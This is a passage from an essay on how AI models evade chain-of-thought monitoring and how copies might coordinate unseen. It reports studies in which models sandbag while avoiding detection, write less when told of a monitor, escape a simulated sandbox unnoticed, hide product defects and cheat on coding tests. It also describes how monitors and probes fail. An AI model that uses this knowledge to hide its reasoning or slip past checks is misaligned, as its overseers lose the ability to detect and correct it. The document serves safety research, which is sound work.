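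Results from March 2026 were reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% at following instructions about their reasoning. The models often wrote that they were failing to follow an instruction but kept failing. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. In an example from the research paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" and succeeded 5% of the time.

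Astra's scores, published six months later, were much higher.

| Chains of thought that followed the instruction | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test, 750 to 1,250 tokens long | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK AISI's test | not given | 48% | 93% |

The two rows report different tests, so their scores aren't comparable, but both show a large rise from Sol to Astra.

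Models have less control over what their reasoning includes as it gets longer. 凤凰网 reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's December study, recent models still struggled to keep specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only models explicitly told to leave content out, and gave no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use.

OpenAI has had to revise its explanation of what makes models able to control their chains of thought. In March it reported that reinforcement learning had cut this ability, called controllability, by more than a factor of ten in a small open-weight model, OLMo-3-7B. But Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's chains of thought, and it doesn't attribute the rise to the architecture. It did find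 that controllability rose along with the ability to work without writing out reasoning. In November, OpenAI concluded from its study of both abilities that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, though it called the two measures imperfect proxies.

The more copies try to keep something out of their text, the more likely it is that at least one will reveal it. If each of 10 copies independently succeeds 93% of the time, there is a 52% chance that at least one fails. With 500 copies, about 35 would fail. Even if each succeeded 99% of the time, the chance that all 500 succeed would be less than 1%. This helps monitoring only when the copies would otherwise write their reasoning down, because a model that can make the choice without writing has nothing to suppress. The 93% is also an average, and the failures may be concentrated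 in particular tasks.

### Shorter traces with less evidence

Astra also writes less reasoning without being asked to. In OpenAI's evaluations, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain-of-thought lengths. Most of the difference came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra's chains of thought were also empty or nearly empty more often. The gap was much smaller for longer chains of thought.

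Longer reasoning didn't close the gap in two of the evaluations, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where the prompt included a patient's opinion. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to that information. The same could happen when a model reasons about its copies. If it left half the processors free because a copy was present, it might write only that its tests didn't need them all.

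On the health questions, though, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In the hint experiments, the chain of thought usually revealed more than the answer, so a monitor should read both. Averaged over all the evaluations, a monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, but a monitor that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

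OpenAI also ran tests in which it told Astra to misbehave. In one, it told Astra to attack a planted target, because Astra seldom did so by itself. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. In a sandbagging test, similar information about monitoring made no clear difference, so its effect evidently depends on the task.

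The text can also be hard to read or unavailable. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning than in earlier models. It also found that users didn't consistently receive summaries of the reasoning. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of them were missing. If an outside monitor depended on these summaries and 80% were missing at random, vr would fall from, say, 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of catching at least one of 500 copies would fall from 99.3% to 63%.

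### Should developers still rely on it?

Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, was working at OpenAI when it released Astra. He wrote that he was deeply worried by the decline in the model's monitorability but that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. People who defend the method are often also worried about its decline, and they disagree more about how far to rely on it than about whether to use it. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues had already called it imperfect and recommended using it alongside other safety methods.

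The case for relying on such a monitor is strongest when agents need to write out their reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematics problems to solve during coding work, choosing ones that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A monitor could also catch elaborate plans, such as two copies dividing up a long series of actions, because the copies would probably have to work out much of the plan in text. But the monitor in this test was looking for irrelevant mathematics. Planning with a copy could be harder to separate from the planning that the job requires, and a model might write out only the parts that look like ordinary work.

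Reading also helps when copies leave each other messages or notes. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that OpenAI's current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, but agents who discuss an attack on a message board do give a monitor a lot of evidence. So does reasoning that one instance writes in a notes file for another, provided the monitor reads the file as well as the transcript of the instance that acts on it.

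Monitors that see only actions miss things too. When the UK AI Security Institute tested one, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped a simulated restricted environment unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. Mythos refused in 64% of all test runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of the total, and the institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, but it would reveal even less about copies whose actions look normal.

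The case against relying on a monitor that reads the reasoning is strongest where a model can act without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI expects that if monitorability keeps falling like this in future models, it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected. This matters most when a model reasons through a simple dilemma silently, because the monitor could miss every such case even if it interpreted every written word correctly.

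Sandbagging is probably the most worrying example, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor looking specifically for sandbagging in the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none for either model, even when it had the full record. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show whether it would sandbag by choice. If copies all sandbagged on the same evaluation, their scores would be consistent, and the developer might take that consistency as a sign that the result was reliable.

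The decline also makes some reassuring results harder to interpret. Astra received about half as many flags for serious violations as Sol, but the monitor relied on the chain of thought, so Astra could receive fewer flags by writing less about its reasons, without behaving any better. The drop in speculation about other agents, from 43% to under 4%, could have the same cause. A separate test with a simulated message board provides some independent evidence that behaviour involving other agents improved. Sol followed improper instructions from other agents 52% of the time, and Astra never did.

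Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, wants companies to agree on shared limits for monitorability, so that none gains an advantage by releasing more capable models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI has said that it won't accept a decline in monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but it didn't give a figure for that limit when it released Astra. A limit based on average scores could still miss coordination between copies, because a model's copies might write openly about most things but all leave out their reasoning about coordinating.

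A better chain of thought would not help a monitor much at the moment of choice if the copies coordinate through shared biases or learned rules, because they may do no reasoning about each other that they could write down. A monitor has a better chance of catching a learned rule during training, while the model is still working out the argument in text. Someone reading samples of Kimi's reasoning during its training could have seen the argument for slashing the price come to dominate. OpenAI's internal monitoring now covers all of Astra's training runs that use tools, so it could in principle detect such a change, if the model wrote about its copies during training and the monitor was looking for it.

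## What could reveal coordination that is never written down?

When a model's chain of thought leaves out its reasoning about its copies, a developer can still examine the copies' choices and, for its own models, their activations. The developer can also train a model to write down more of this reasoning.

### A pattern that no single transcript shows

Suppose one instance of a coding model writes code and another reviews it on 1,000 jobs. In 100 jobs the writer skips the tests, and in 100 the reviewer approves the code without running them. Either lapse is fairly harmless if the other instance does its part, but if both happen in the same job, untested code goes through.

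| Jobs out of 1,000 | Expected if the lapses are unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both skip the tests | 10 | 50 |
| Only the writer skips them | 90 | 50 |
| Only the reviewer skips them | 90 | 50 |
| Neither skips them | 810 | 850 |

Each instance has a lapse rate of 10% in both columns, so someone who reads the 2,000 transcripts one at a time will see two slightly careless instances. The excess appears only when the developer matches the transcripts job by job. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes an experiment in which Makins and colleagues split an attack among several instances. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

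The two instances could produce fifty coincidences without coordinating if they share a bias against slow tests. Suppose 200 of the jobs have very slow tests, and each instance independently skips tests in half of those jobs and in no others. Both would then skip tests in about 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 jobs. The baseline therefore has to come from jobs of the same kind.

The developer can then rerun the jobs and change only what the instances are told about each other. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt written for this purpose, which describes the others as "the same model, with the same weights". The comparison prompt should also mention another agent, because Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperate more when a prompt merely mentions a similarity score. If slow tests explain all the coincidences, there will be about 50 with either prompt.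 If there are only 10 when each instance is told the other is a different model, then being told it faces a copy affects which jobs it skips tests in, even if each instance still skips them in 100 jobs. Copies could produce this pattern by settling on the same cue for when to skip, such as a round ticket number.

The comparison doesn't show whether the copies reason about each other or follow a learned rule. A model that recognises the rerun as a test may also behave differently, often without writing that it has noticed.

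### Guessing the same page title

Tan and colleagues' main experiment shows how much copies can do with no chain of thought. Up to 128 copies took the same four-question quiz, and each had the answers to two questions in its private notes. They shared a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's post only by guessing its exact title. The prompt forbade sharing answers and didn't mention copies. The five models that were tested at every group size replied only with a title, a note or an answer.

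On average, the copies found and used another copy's answer in 17% of the cases where they could have when there were two copies, and in 56% when there were 128. Gemma 3 27B reached 93%. The copies could find each other's answers because they favoured the same titles. Qwen3-8B, for example, used the question's wording for 51% of its titles.

To check whether large groups do anything beyond this, Tan and colleagues calculated what to expect if the copies act independently. If each of h holders posts the answer under a given title with probability π, a copy that looks there finds it with probability 1 − (1 − π)^h. Suppose π is 0.4 for the titles where half of the copies look, and the other half look under titles that nobody else uses. Copies then find the answer 20% of the time with one holder and 49% with eight, even though no copy behaves differently.

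Predictions of this kind, based only on games between two copies, were within a median of 2 points of the actual rates for groups of up to 16. From 32 copies upwards, four of the five models shared more than predicted. With 128 copies, Gemma's predicted rate was 79%, but its actual rate was 93%. The researchers traced this excess to what the copies read. When they planted a page from a 64-copy game in games between two copies of Gemma, the share of readers who then posted their own answer rose from 20% to 63%. An excess over the independent baseline is therefore a reason to investigate, but the cause may just be copies following each other's example.

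Economics provides another kind of baseline, the prices sellers would set in a Nash equilibrium. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared these with the prices nine models set in markets with two or three sellers. The model whose written reasoning best matched how it actually set prices still set them above the equilibrium level. The most collusive model openly reported its intent to cooperate but gave an inaccurate account of how it reached its prices. The prices were evidence of collusion whether or not the written reasoning was accurate.

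### What a probe learns

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The usual kind multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. Researchers collect activations from two kinds of example, such as agents that collude and agents that don't, and adjust the weights until the scores separate them. They often report the AUROC, the probability that a random example of the first kind scores higher than a random example of the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

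The probe learns whatever differs between the two kinds of example, which may not be the difference the researchers meant it to detect. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) mainly uses groups of two colluders and two honest agents in its experiments, and acknowledges that its probes could be responding to surface features of the prompts. Mohsin and Rahman tested for this problem in simulated committees where some agents were secretly instructed to push for a particular option. They added agents that got the same instruction but refused to follow it.

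| What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, using a published probe method | 0.46 |
| Colluders from refusers, after training on refusers too | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the context | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to join from those that refused, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights from honest agents | 0.995 |

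The published method couldn't tell colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman's own probe could, but mostly because the refusers' prompts contained a sentence saying they had declined. When every agent got the same prompt and chose freely, a probe trained on their choices still did better than chance. But at a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of the harmless discussions, it caught only 45% of the attempts to collude.

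The last row is the closest to a learned disposition, because no prompt mentioned collusion. Probes identified these agents even from messages they wrote before publicly arguing for their option. However, the training that gave the agents this goal may have left other traces in their activations, and the probes could be using those.

A probe for the belief "the others will choose as I do" would need equally careful examples. If researchers compared prompts that mention copies with prompts that don't, the probe might only learn to detect the word "copy". It would be better if both prompts described a player with the same weights, and differed only in whether that player's choices had mostly matched the model's in earlier games or been unrelated to them. The researchers should then test the probe on prompts that never state the correlation but include a log from which the model could infer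 it.

A high AUROC on that test would show that the activations carry information about the correlation, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to subtract the corresponding pattern from the activations and see whether the model cooperates less. A low AUROC would also be inconclusive, because the information could be in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. And a model that follows the rule "leave room for copies" may represent the other agent as a copy without representing what that copy will do.

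Probes may work better on copies than on a mixture of models, because the same pattern of activations should mean much the same thing in every copy. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tested a monitor on simulated bidders that colluded through text or hidden activations. The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when all the bidders ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different models. The monitor could intercept messages between these bidders, but copies that coordinate only by predicting each other send none.

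### When the reasoning steps are latent

Some experimental models replace most of their written reasoning with latent steps. Instead of choosing a token, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input, repeats this several times and then writes its answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much harder such models are to monitor. It compared models trained with two latent reasoning methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, to models that write their steps and models that answer immediately. All of them started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small model.

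The monitors had to detect when a model relied on a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020. As in the earlier hint experiments, a model counted as relying on the hint if adding it changed its answer to the suggested one. But these hints were correct, so a monitor couldn't detect reliance from a strange answer alone. Because some models ignored the hints, the researchers first trained all of them to use hints more.

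Probes on the activations at the answer were the best monitors in most cases. The table gives their average AUROC on questions from their training datasets and from new datasets.

| How the model reasons | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | Everyday questions, same dataset | Everyday questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Writes its steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
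| Latent steps (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent steps (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Losing the written steps made little difference in maths. But on everyday questions, the probes for the latent models became much less accurate when the dataset changed, and the SIM-CoT probe did barely better than guessing. This matters for copies because a developer can't collect training examples from every situation in which the copies might meet.

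Written steps helped a monitor mainly when they contradicted the answer. In maths, the answer contradicted the last written calculation in 79% of the cases where the model relied on a hint, and in 4% of other cases. On everyday questions, a model could find plausible support for almost any answer, and the written steps gave the monitor no advantage. A choice such as leaving half the processors free is more like an everyday question, because there are several good reasons for it.

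Ferreira and colleagues' method would suit a study of copies. Researchers could run each dilemma twice, once with a copy and once with a different model, and label the cases where the choice changes. A probe trained on those labels would target signs that the model used the information that it was facing a copy, which is more informative than detecting that the model has that information. But the hint experiment involved one very small model with induced behaviour, and it didn't cover recurrent depth, the technique that press reports attribute to Astra.

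### Turning activations into text

A probe tests only for what its designers chose, whereas the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic uses to check for unwritten test awareness can reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Each NLA consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation points in nearly the same direction as the original. The paper also describes a different tool, the activation oracle, which is a version of the monitored model that answers questions about its activations.

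*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which introduced NLAs, reports that AI agents equipped with one were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without one. But training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, even if some of its statements are false. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), NLAs make false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training doesn't make these claims less frequent.

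Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training, descriptions of activations became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained more unsupported details. Chen's alternative method trains the describing model on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single one. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

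The newest tests, from November 2026, come closest to what a study of copies would need. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge a model hadn't stated, whether a hint had misled it, and whether it was making something up without saying so. Results improved when the NLA could use several layers and positions at once. All the scores rose early in training, but some fell again as training continued.

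If an NLA described an activation as "expects the other instance to do the same", that would be weak evidence on its own, because NLA descriptions can include false details. Researchers could compare how often such descriptions appear when the other party is a copy and when it is a different model. A large difference would be hard to explain as random error, but the NLA might be repeating what the prompt said about the other party.

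### Training models to write more down

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to make chains of thought more informative about what a model does next. Their method samples several chains of thought for the same prompt and checks how likely the model's output is after each one. For an output one token long, the reward is

ln(probability after its own chain of thought) − ln(average probability after all of them).

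Suppose there are four chains of thought, and the choice to leave room has a probability of 0.8 after the chain of thought that originally led to it and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the choice is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. The method concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given text, to discourage it from developing a private code.

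The researchers tested it on models whose chains of thought had become less informative. One had learned to hide from a monitor that it was cheating on coding problems. Another had learned from invented documents to hide product defects from customers and to disguise its reasoning about hiding them.

| | Misbehaviour, before and after | Share of it the monitor caught | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
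| Cheating on code | 86% → 27% | 1% → 37% | 53 → 237 |
| Denying defects | 56% → 25% | 40% → 93% | 124 → 122 |

The coding model's chains of thought became more than four times as long, which makes the model more expensive to run. Length alone didn't explain the gain, since the monitor caught only 4% of the cheating by a model that was simply rewarded for writing more. In a third case, where a model had learned to write very short chains of thought, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether such gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade monitoring.

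The more predictable the copies' choice is from the prompt, the less this training encourages them to explain it. For example, if a model always leaves room for a copy, that choice is equally likely after every chain of thought, so the reward is zero whether or not the text gives the real reason. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that a monitor needs the chain of thought to carry some information about the output, but that this isn't enough, because the monitor may fail to extract it.

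Another approach is to give the model less room for unwritten reasoning. Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, added an exit after every fifth layer of a network. At each exit, the model can stop computing and output its token. The researchers first trained the model to exit when further layers would hardly change its prediction. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

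task score − λ × average exit layer − β × departure from the original model's predictions,

so a larger λ pushes the model to stop earlier.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions about what other people know and believe rose from 47% to between 55% and 60% during the reinforcement learning. Its answers were slightly less coherent than the original model's. But the share of layers it used fell only from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some runs. In a 40-layer network, 95% would still be 38 layers. Pavlova and colleagues didn't test whether the chains of thought became easier to monitor.

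Cutting a few layers is unlikely to force a model to write out a short argument about its copies. The early-exit method also gives the most computation to tokens that are hard to predict, which may include the tokens that express a difficult choice about a copy. If the model has learned a rule for copies, the choice may be easy to predict, and it could exit early and still follow the rule.

### A safety case in two parts

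A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument that its AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes one in two parts. The developer first shows that the model can't do the dangerous thing without its chain of thought, then that a monitor would notice if the model used its chain of thought to do it.

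For the first part, the developer runs its usual tests of dangerous abilities but prevents the model from writing any reasoning. Schulz warns that this can overstate what the model can do without written reasoning if the model works through the problem in its reply instead. The tests can also understate that ability if the testers leave out filler tokens that would have helped, or if the model does badly on purpose.

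Testing too few copies can also understate the danger. In Tan and colleagues' game, Qwen3-8B without a chain of thought found and used forbidden answers in 21% of its chances with two copies and 87% with 128. A developer that tested only pairs would badly underestimate the danger from many copies, unless it also calculated what a larger group could do.

The first part may hold for an elaborate plan, in which copies have to agree on many linked choices, but it fails for simple coordination. Copies in the quiz passed answers to each other without written reasoning, and Gemini cooperated without it in a prisoner's dilemma when told that the other player was similar.

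If a plan does need written reasoning, the second part requires evidence that a monitor would catch it. To test this, Schulz recommends telling the model how the monitor works, suggesting ways to hide its reasoning and giving it unmonitored space to prepare. If any prompt lets the model evade the monitor, the developer should assume that the model could also do so in wide deployment, where it might read the same advice. A single published scheme could reach every copy. Outsiders would find it hard to check a developer's evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends four indicators for companies to publish, and found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four.

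A model can act on a learned disposition to favour copies without a chain of thought, so the first part fails, and the second may fail too because there may be no reasoning to reveal. Schulz accepts that any route to catastrophe without monitorable reasoning needs a separate safety case. For copies, that case could rest on behavioural tests that vary the other party's identity, and on limits to the harm that two lenient instances could do together.

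Using a different model as the reviewer could also help, but only if it doesn't share the writer's habits. Tan and colleagues calculated how often two players would independently choose the same page title. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B would match 64% of the time, while Gemma and Qwen3-8B, which come from different companies, would match 5% of the time. But Gemma and Qwen3-32B would match 45% of the time, more often than two copies of Qwen3-32B (36%). A developer would therefore have to measure how often two models make the same choices before relying on one to check the other.
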